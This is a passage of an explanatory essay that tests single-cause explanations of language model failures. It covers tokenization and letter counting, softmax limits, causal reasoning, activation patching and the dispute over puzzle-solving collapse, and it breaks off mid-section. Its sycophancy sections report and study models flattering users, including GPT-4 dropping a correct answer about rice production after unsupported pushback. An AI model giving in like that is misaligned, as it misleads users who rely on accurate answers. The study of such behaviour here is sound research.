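# How well single-mechanism explanations of language model failures hold up

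## What is a single-mechanism explanation, and which parts of a language model get the blame?

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. They can handle hard questions in law or programming, yet they fail at some tasks that people find trivial. In the best-known example from 2024, users asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, how many r's there are in "strawberry", and it tended to answer two instead of three. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked nine models the same kind of question about 500 randomly chosen words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the other eight scored between 27.2% and 60.8%.

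Models read tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, rather than individual letters. This is the usual explanation for why they miscount letters. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), they get the count wrong because "they never see the word". *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) goes further and gives the same one-word answer, tokenization, for why models cannot spell, reverse a string or do simple arithmetic.

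A single-mechanism explanation is a claim that one component of a model, or one choice in its training, is the only cause or by far the main cause of a kind of failure. Such explanations are popular partly because they suggest a direct fix, such as getting rid of tokens if tokens are the problem. Judging these explanations takes some knowledge of what the components do.

### From a sentence to the next token

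When a user types "How many r's are in strawberry?", a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens and replaces each one with an integer. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of symbols. In an example from Karpathy's lecture, the most common pair in the string "aaabdaaabac" is "aa", so the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, Z. It then replaces "ab" with Y and "ZY" with X, which shortens the string from eleven characters to five symbols, "XdXac". OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

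Tokenizers split text based on how often character sequences occur, so the splits can look arbitrary. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps 127 as one token but splits 677 into two. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A leading space or capital letters also produce different tokens for the same word.

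The model looks up each integer in an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers, or vector, per token. Training sets these numbers, so the row for "berry" carries information about the word's letters only if training has put it there. This is a weaker claim than "the model never sees the word", and much of the argument about tokenization depends on the difference between the two.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models share the same design, the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions: it computes a score for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Its individual units are the "neurons" that some explanations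 single out. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the vector $h$ at each position:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

Every part adds its output to the same total, so a later layer can strengthen or cancel what an earlier one added. This makes it hard to tell whether one part caused a failure just by looking at what that part does.

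The function that turns attention scores into weights is the softmax. For a list of scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ it gives item $i$ the weight

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights sum to one, and none is exactly zero. If the scores stay within a fixed range, each item's weight must shrink as the list gets longer. This is called dispersion. Petar Veličković and colleagues argued in 2024 that dispersion prevents attention from staying concentrated on a few items when an input is much longer than those used in training.

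The model uses the softmax again at the end. The output layer computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary from the final vector, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In 2017, Zhilin Yang and colleagues argued that the output layer is too narrow to express all the probability distributions needed to model natural language, a limit they named the softmax bottleneck.

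In the last step, sampling, the program picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). It then appends the token to the text and runs the whole process again. In simple cases, the logits already determine the answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, and generated answers with greedy decoding. With two exceptions, the letter a checkpoint wrote matched the letter with the highest logit at least 98.5% of the time. Sampling has more chances to cause errors in longer answers, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next.

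### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.61. Training changes $\theta$ little by little to bring the average down. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so a false sentence in the training text counts exactly as much as a true one of the same length.

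Developers also train language models with teacher forcing, meaning that the model always predicts from the correct earlier tokens. In use, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that small errors must therefore pile up over a long answer. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued in 2024 that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to plan in the first place. The same year, Ouail Kitouni and colleagues blamed the fixed left-to-right order of prediction for cases where a model learns "A is B" but fails to produce "B is A".

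Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Preference training comes next, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowd-workers compare several responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score well with the reward model. The reward therefore estimates what raters would like, which only partly overlaps with what is true. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preferred and rejected responses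 without a separate reward model. Some add a last round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Hallucination, sycophancy and reasoning failure

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact, such as a made-up date of birth for someone the model has no information about. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues traced the problem to the statistics of pretraining and to tests that reward a guess over "I don't know". The same year, Gao and colleagues linked it to a very small share of a model's neurons.

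Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user objected without offering a reason or another answer. The model then apologized and switched to India, citing data from the FAO, the United Nations food agency.

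In a reasoning failure, the model gets a multi-step task wrong even though it has the information each step needs. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) describes an experiment in which a standard transformer correctly spelled "strawberry" letter by letter and then counted two r's. In *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), the blogger legoktm discusses an exchange in which ChatGPT found one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them up to three, and still maintained that "strawberry" has two.

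Tokenization alone does not easily explain cases like these, because the letters, or the right subtotals, were already in the text the model was working from. *State Stream Transformer* therefore suggests that tokenization interacts with poorly learned reasoning patterns. In a transcript from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a model located the r's at positions 3, 8 and 9, then wrote, "But I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs". This looks more like a model sticking to its first guess than one missing information about letters.

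The categories also overlap. The claim about Indian rice is sycophantic, but it is also a plausible falsehood with a source attached, so a test that checked only accuracy could count it as a hallucination. Which component a researcher suspects may therefore depend on how they classify the wrong answer.

### Which component, and how much of the blame?

The best-known explanations pair components with failures as follows.

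| Component blamed | Failure it is said to cause | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Miscounting letters, poor spelling, weak arithmetic | Karpathy and Turgutlu |
| Softmax in attention | Errors on long inputs | Veličković and colleagues, 2024 |
| Softmax in the output layer | Wrong next-token probabilities, and through them false or repetitive text | Arguments that build on Zhilin Yang and colleagues, 2017 |
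| Next-token loss with teacher forcing | Failures of planning and long reasoning | LeCun; Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024 |
| Left-to-right prediction | Learning "A is B" without "B is A" | Kitouni and colleagues, 2024 |
| Pretraining statistics and the grading of tests | Hallucination | Kalai and colleagues, 2025 |
| The reward in RLHF | Sycophancy | A "widely held view", according to Yao and colleagues |
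| A small set of neurons | Hallucination | Gao and colleagues, 2025 |

A table like this doesn't show how strong each claim is. The strongest claim is that the component is the only cause, so removing it would eliminate the failure. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues come close to this in *The Strawberry Problem*, where they write that models fail at letter counting "due to a fundamental limitation: tokenization". A weaker claim is that the component is the main cause, so removing it would eliminate most of the failure. Yang and colleagues find that this is the prevailing view of preference training's role in sycophancy, and they dispute it. The weakest claim is that the component is one contributor, so removing it would help, perhaps only a little. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) makes only this weakest claim, concluding that preference data can contain "localized agreement pressure"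 that varies with the topic and with whether the user is right.

An explanation counts as single-mechanism only if it names one mechanism as the sole or main cause of a failure. Evidence can rule out such a claim without ruling out a weaker one. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) concludes that tokenization "does not play a fundamental role" in counting errors, but it could still play a small one. A claim's verb can also indicate how much it attributes to the mechanism. In the title *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), "amplifies," unlike "introduces," implies that the tendency existed before RLHF.

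People easily lose such distinctions when they repeat a finding. Sharma and colleagues studied five assistants, examined the human preference data behind this kind of training, and concluded that sycophancy was "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses". The conclusion is hedged with "likely" and "in part" because all five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so comparing them could not show how a model without that training would behave.

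Among later papers, *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) keeps both hedges, "likely" and "in part". *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) keeps only "in part". *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) drops both, stating that techniques like RLHF "introduce unintended side effects like sycophancy" and citing Sharma and colleagues among others. The trade press went furthest. CoinGeek's *AI systems favor sycophancy over truthful answers says new report* tells readers that, in the researchers' own view, "the problem stems from" using RLHF, although the researchers claimed only a partial and probable influence.

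Claims about how often something happens can also change when later papers cite them. Sharma and colleagues reported that people tended to prefer truthful answers, but preferred well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time". *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) restates this as a preference for sycophantic answers "at significant rates" and presents it as confirmation that sycophancy is built into training on human preferences.

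Yang and colleagues complain that writers have widely repeated the claim about preference training "without explicit additional testing". This repetition affects how researchers try to fix sycophancy. Yao and colleagues note that work on reducing it often assumes the strong version of the claim and subtracts a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. If preference training is only one contributor, that fix could work as intended and still leave any sycophancy the model learned earlier.

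## What evidence would show that one component causes a failure?

Whether a component is the only cause of a failure, the main cause or one contributor depends on what "cause" means. A cause is necessary if the failure never happens without it, and sufficient if the failure always happens when it is present. A contributing cause makes the failure more likely but is neither. Few everyday causes are both necessary and sufficient, and in *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) offered an account of what people usually mean when they call something a cause anyway.

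Mackie's example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. It was one needed part of a set of conditions that together were enough. Mackie calls this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, $A$ is an INUS condition of a result $P$ if

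$$P \iff (A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y$$

where $X$ stands for the other conditions that $A$ needs, $Y$ stands for all the other ways to get $P$, and neither $A$ nor $X$ is enough alone.

In letter counting, $A$ might be tokens that hide the letters, and $X$ might be training that rarely includes spelled-out words. Better training could then remove much of the failure without changing the tokenizer. That would not show that the tokenizer played no part in causing the failure.

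Mackie also points out that a question like "What causes influenza?" is incomplete until someone says which cases to compare. The virus explains why some people in the general population get influenza and others don't, but something else must explain why only some of the people exposed to it get sick. Similarly, tokenization might explain why models count letters worse than people do, but not why one model counts better than another with the same tokenizer.

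Later philosophers have doubted that such regularities are enough to define causation. *Reductive INUS theory* presents a case where even a strict modern version of the account cannot pick out a single causal structure from the regularities. With language models, researchers can often go further by changing a component and seeing what happens.

### Why shares of the blame may not add up

Even a well-controlled experiment may not show that a component causes one fixed share of a model's failures. In a hypothetical example, a model fails 60% of the tasks in a test, and researchers can fix component A, component B or both.

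| What the researchers fix | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| A alone | 55% |
| B alone | 50% |
| A and B | 10% |

Fixing only component A lowers the failure rate from 60% to 55%, fixing only B lowers it to 50%, and fixing both lowers it to 10%. A therefore accounts for 5 points or 40, depending on whether B is still broken, and B accounts for 10 or 45, depending on A. If no fix makes the model fail a task it previously got right, at least 35% of the tasks recover only when the researchers fix both components. On those tasks, either fault alone is enough to produce a wrong answer.

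A team that tested only A would report that it barely matters, while a team whose model already had B fixed would report that A causes nearly all of the failure. Averaging each component's effect over the two orders of fixing gives 22.5 points for A and 27.5 for B. These add up to the full 50 points, but neither average predicts the result of any actual fix. Conversely, if a failure needs both faults at once, fixing either one removes all of it, so each component seems to be the whole cause.

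Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt warned in 2018 that machine learning papers often credit an improvement to a new architecture when better-tuned training settings produced it. The same mistake is easy to make when explaining failures. If a new model spells better than the last one, but has a new tokenizer, more data and longer training, any of the three could be the reason.

### From correlation to retraining

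The table ranks the main kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest. Replication comes last because it can strengthen any of the others.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across inputs | Failures are more common where the suspected cause is stronger | Whether something else, such as word length, drives both |
| Changed inputs | Some feature of the input matters | Which feature: spacing out a word's letters changes its tokens, its length and its format |
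| Inference-time intervention | A change to activations or decoding changes this model's answers | Whether the original fault lay where the change was made |
| Activation patching | Which internal places carry the difference between two prompts | How training produced that difference, and whether a repair there would work |
| Retraining ablation | Whether the failure still develops without the component | Whether a result from a small, affordable model holds for a large one |
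| Replication on other model families | The result is more than a quirk of one model | Whether the families share training data or design choices that produce the same error |

Probes give correlational evidence, even though they look inside the model. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In most layers, the probes identified how often a letter occurs in a word with over 80% accuracy, while the models' own answers were close to chance. A probe can therefore find information that the model fails to use.

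Retraining ablation is the most direct test of a claim about training, because it shows whether the failure develops without the suspected cause. It takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually do it on small models. The other methods don't change the trained weights, and activation patching is the most precise of them.

### Activation patching, step by step

Datta and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. The procedure has four steps:

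1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is", and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, such as "The number of p's in apple is".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one place, for example the output of one attention head at one position, with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output moves back toward the clean prompt's answer.

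The measure is a difference in logits, $\Delta$. It takes the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer, here "1", and subtracts the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers. The share of the clean behavior that the patch restores is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch. The patch then restores 2 of the 4 points lost, a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch makes no difference, and a negative score means it pushes the model away from the right answer. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the relevant information travels.

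On letter counting, the patching map showed only mild effects scattered over many layers, and no attention head clearly specialized in passing on information about letters. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model already favored the right answer on the clean prompt, since otherwise there would be little to restore. Their patching results therefore describe how a model reaches a correct count. Explaining why it usually miscounts takes a further argument, and they did not test a repair.

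The place that patching identifies is not necessarily the right place for a repair. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where models store facts, and compared the results with methods that rewrite a fact by changing the model's weights. Across several models, datasets and editing methods, how well an edit worked was essentially unrelated to where tracing located the fact. Two well-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, succeed by changing layers 4 to 9 even when tracing locates the fact elsewhere. A repair that works at layer 6 therefore does not show that the fault was at layer 6.

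Ablating part of a trained model can also give misleading results. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Tom McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and found that another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have trained them to compensate. An ablation that changes little therefore doesn't show that the component was unimportant, because another layer may have taken over its function.

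McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of whichever token is leading. This complicates another of Datta and colleagues' findings, that late layers suppress the correct count, because some of that suppression could happen to any leading answer, right or wrong. Comparing prompts that a model gets right with prompts that it gets wrong would help to separate this general effect from suppression specific to the correct count.

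### Is there a failure to explain? The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

All these methods assume that the failure is real. In June 2025, a paper from Apple started a public argument over exactly that. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step:

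- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two groups of $n$ checkers on a line swap places in at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
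- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

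Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, welcomed the result in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) but admitted that many people also fail with eight disks. Other readers doubted the tests. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* says the paper makes a classic blunder by favoring a grand hypothesis over mundane explanations of a test result.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, proposed two such explanations. One was that some River Crossing failures came from puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later limited the test to five pairs. They maintained that their finding stood, because most of their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

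Lawsen also proposed that the models ran out of tokens or stopped early to save them. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks, and Lawsen conceded that accuracy collapsed at well under 12. But some models had written that they would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program instead of a list of moves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials.

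The two sides' explanations predict different kinds of wrong answer. A model that stops to save space should leave a list that is correct but unfinished. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. This is strong evidence against running out of room as the main cause. The models' success at writing programs shows that they knew the algorithm, but carrying it out by hand is a different task from writing it down.

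Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the failure by running DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding. The model collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Removing random sampling therefore made the failure slightly worse, at least in this one model.

Independent reruns upheld part of the original result. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. The original test therefore caused the failures with six or more pairs,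 but several 2025 models did have trouble with eight disks.

Results from 2026 show that the limits are changing. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy and asked for one move per call, so the models didn't have to plan or write a long answer. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step, with up to 12 disks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at a version of Blocks World.

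In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro lasted longest overall, but both failed at the higher levels of several puzzles. This is weaker evidence of a reasoning limit because the researchers count unfinished or unreadable answers as a "collapse", which creates the same ambiguity Lawsen complained about.

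In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames Apple's results on a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue", but cites no rerun of Apple's tests. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, thinks Apple found a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer models have raised this limit unevenly. If models with the same basic design no longer fail at eight disks, that design cannot by itself explain why the 2025 models did.

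### Why a proof that errors must occur does not explain the error rate

A common explanation for failures on long puzzles is that small errors compound. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, makes its errors independently and never corrects one. Its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

For any $p$ below 1, this falls toward zero as $n$ grows. Under these assumptions, it is a theorem that every fallible model eventually fails. But with eight disks, a model that gets 99.99% of moves right succeeds about 97% of the time, one that gets 99.9% right succeeds 77% of the time, and one that gets 99% right succeeds only 8% of the time. The theorem is true of all three models, so it cannot explain why a particular model fails as often as it does. The failure rate depends on $p$, which the theorem takes as given.

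Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the errors of pretrained models, but it has a similar limit. If the bound were 5% and the observed error rate were 40%, something else would have to account for the other 35 points.

A theorem may also rest on assumptions that don't hold for real models, such as an equal chance of error at every step. Pushkin and Abbé found that models playing Checker Jumping got most steps right almost every time, but on a few hard steps o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Taking a majority vote over many attempts did not help on those steps, because the model kept making the same mistake. Letting the models look several moves ahead did help, and o4-mini then solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers on each side.

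### Five questions to ask of any claim

1. Does the failure survive a fair test? The task must have a solution, the model needs enough room to give it, and the grading has to separate wrong answers from unfinished ones.
2. Does removing the component remove the failure? If the failure shrinks only partly, the component is a contributor. If nothing changes, researchers still need to remove it together with other suspects, in case one of them is enough to cause the failure or makes up for the missing part.
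3. Does adding the component create the failure? To find out, researchers need a model that has neither. For RLHF and sycophancy, that means checking whether the model was already sycophantic before its preference training.
4. Do rival explanations predict something different? If hidden letters are the whole problem, a model that miscounts the r's in a word should have no trouble counting whole words in a list. If the model is bad at counting in general, it should get both wrong.
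5. Does the result transfer to other models? The same symptom can have different causes in different models. In Pushkin and Abbé's tests, the hard steps in Checker Jumping were largely different from one model to the next.

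## Does tokenization cause failures at counting letters and doing arithmetic?

Before training a language model, developers run byte-pair encoding on a large body of text to learn which pairs of symbols to merge. The algorithm starts from single characters (strictly, bytes, the units in which computers store text) and records the merges in order. To split a new word, the tokenizer starts from the word's letters and applies the merges in that order.

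Real merge lists run to tens of thousands of entries, but an invented list of seven is enough for "strawberry":

1. e + r → er
2. s + t → st
3. r + y → ry
4. a + w → aw
5. st + r → str
6. er + ry → erry
7. b + erry → berry

After the fourth merge, the word's ten letters have become "st", "r", "aw", "b", "er" and "ry". After the seventh, they are "str", "aw" and "berry", and no merge on the list joins these. GPT-4's tokenizer also splits the word this way, but other developers' tokenizers can differ a lot. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes nine tokens in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok.

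The model receives "strawberry" as three integers, which don't show that the first token contains one r, the second none and the third two. The strong form of the claim is that models miscount letters because tokens hide them, so a model that read letters directly would count correctly.

Cosma and colleagues add that training doesn't easily solve the problem because ordinary text gives a model little evidence about the letters inside each token. A word completely determines its letters, but people almost never write about those letters because any reader can see them.

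### Counting without seeing the letters

A model doesn't need to see letters to count them. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that the number of times a letter $a$ occurs in a text is the sum of its counts in the text's tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\#_a(\text{text}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \#_a(z_i)$$

A vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token and add up the counts it needs. If "strawberry" is split into three tokens containing 1, 0 and 2 r's, the total is 3. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 26 letters, the table would have about 1.3 million entries, most of them zero.

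The proof shows that tokens don't make letter counting impossible. It doesn't show that any model has learned the table or adds up its entries reliably, and Boman warns against treating a result about capacity as a result about a trained model. The proof also covers only counting. To find the position of the last r in "strawberry", a model needs the number of letters in "str" and "aw" and the position of the last r within "berry". Hidden letters should therefore make locating a letter harder than counting it.

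To test how hard it is to learn which characters tokens contain, Cosma and colleagues trained small models, with about 10 million parameters, on 19 artificial text-editing tasks. Twelve of these involved letters, such as removing every r from a sentence. The models learned the letter tasks suddenly and late in training, and later still when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens longer. When the researchers added a small module that gave the models access to the characters in each token, the models learned quickly and vocabulary size no longer mattered. Tokenization clearly slowed learning in these models, although none of the tasks involved counting.

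### What happens when researchers separate the letters?

The simplest test on a trained model is to separate the letters so that each gets its own token. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked it to count one of the letters. Some strings were unbroken, so the tokenizer grouped their letters. In others, quotation marks and commas kept each letter in a separate token. The model either answered directly or worked step by step. The table shows its accuracy at counting a's, averaged over 1,000 strings.

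| Length of string | Unbroken, direct answer | Separated, direct answer | Unbroken, step by step | Separated, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | 30.1% | 50.7% | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 letters | 15.1% | 15.8% | 9.1% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 letters | 6.4% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 56.1% |

On strings of 20 to 30 letters, separating the letters raised accuracy by less than one point, and working step by step lowered it by six. Doing both raised it by more than 66 points. The share of errors attributable to tokenization in this test therefore depends on whether the model works step by step.

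Zhang and colleagues explain why the two fixes depend on each other. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can update a running count only a limited number of times before it answers. If the model writes down the count after each letter, that limit no longer applies. But the count still goes wrong if the model can't identify the letters in the next token.

Xu and Ma came to the opposite conclusion, that the popular explanation based on tokenization was wrong. They overrode the tokenizer to split the word in question into single-letter tokens and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Accuracy across their models was similar or worse. They also tried putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, but none of these separators helped every model.

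The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Xu and Ma tested the single-letter tokens with a plain question and no instruction to reason. That setup is closest to the "separated, direct answer" column above, where Zhang and colleagues found a clear gain only for the shortest strings.

When Xu and Ma asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, with ordinary tokens, it came close to 100% on all their counting tasks. GPT-4o mini's poor step-by-step scores on unbroken strings probably reflect both a weaker model and less familiar text. A model that can spell "strawberry" can write the letters out before counting them, which gives each letter its own token. But it has had far less chance to learn the spelling of tokens from random strings of a's and b's.

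Training can also reduce the errors without any change to the tokenizer. Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on letter-counting examples that included worked reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But the fine-tuned model got worse at counting all the letters in a word (from 74.6% to 64.4%) and at counting distinct letters (from 57.8% to 35.0%).

Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CHARBENCH*, object to experiments that insert extra characters to break up a word, because this also makes the input longer and less like the model's training text. Accuracy might rise because of the list format rather than the splitting, or fall because the format is unfamiliar, even if splitting the word helps.

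Splitting a word into single-letter tokens avoids part of this objection, because the text stays the same. Boman recommends this test as the stronger one where a model's interface allows it. But a model that has nearly always received "berry" as one token may handle five separate letters badly, so the lack of improvement doesn't show how well a model trained on individual letters from the start would do.

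### Do longer tokens or more tokens lead to more errors?

Uzan and Pinter looked for patterns in models' errors on unmodified words. Their benchmark uses more than 10,000 words of 4 to 10 letters. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, to count a letter and to find its first or last position. They then computed the correlation between each property of a word and getting the answer right. A negative correlation means that accuracy fell as the property increased, and one near zero means there was almost no relationship.

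| Property | Counting a letter | Finding its first position | Finding its last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Length of the token holding the letter | not applicable | −0.23 | −0.15 |

For counting, the number of tokens barely mattered. The models did worse on longer words, and worse still when the letter occurred several times. For locating a letter, the length of the token containing it mattered, and for GPT-4o it was the strongest predictor (about −0.25 on both tasks). We would expect this pattern if models have learned roughly which letters a token contains but not their exact order.

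These correlations can't show whether tokenization causes the failures, because the models received every word in the test as tokens. Comparing two-token words with three-token words doesn't show what would happen without tokens. Splitting a word into more tokens could also help by making its letters easier to identify, but hurt by leaving more partial counts to add up.

Tokenization can't explain why one model does better than another that shares its tokenizer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini use the same tokenizer, but GPT-4o found the last position of a letter 63% of the time and GPT-4o mini only 27%.

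*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gives tokenization a larger role. It tested eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, by asking them to count all the characters in a string. Half the strings were English words, and half were random letters with the same length distribution. Random letters rarely form common pairs, so the tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces, with 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English. Across all six of the benchmark's tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them, though they should have been harder if unfamiliar text were the problem.

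That supports tokenization as a contributor, although most comparisons showed no significant difference. Larni and colleagues also found that, without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. This result is harder to interpret because words with more tokens are usually longer, and Uzan and Pinter's results suggest that length alone would lower accuracy.

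The one-token words are also a problem for the strong claim. Each is represented by a single integer that shows none of its letters, yet the models gave the right length for 43 of 44. They had apparently learned a fact about the spelling of each of those tokens, much as Boman's table would require. They struggled more when they had to combine several tokens.

### What happens when a model learns from bytes instead of tokens?

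The most direct test is to train models with and without tokens. Edman and Fraser (2026) did this at two sizes in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*. The smaller models had 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and were trained on a billion words. The larger ones had 24 layers and about 400 million parameters, and were trained on four billion words.

At each size, one model read ordinary subword tokens and the others read bytes, which for English means one letter at a time. Byte-level models are slow because a text has many more letters than tokens, so most recent designs use a hierarchy to save time. The first few layers process every byte, most layers work on one position per word, and the last few process every byte again. Edman and Fraser compared several of these designs with a model that used bytes in every layer.

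After general training, they gave each model 500 examples of each kind of task in CUTE, a benchmark of text manipulation. Its tasks include spelling a word, checking whether it contains a letter, and inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. Most also have a version that manipulates whole words instead of letters. In one condition, the models trained only on these examples, and in the other, the examples made up 1% of a mix with general text, which is closer to how developers train real models. The table gives the scores of some of the 12-layer models.

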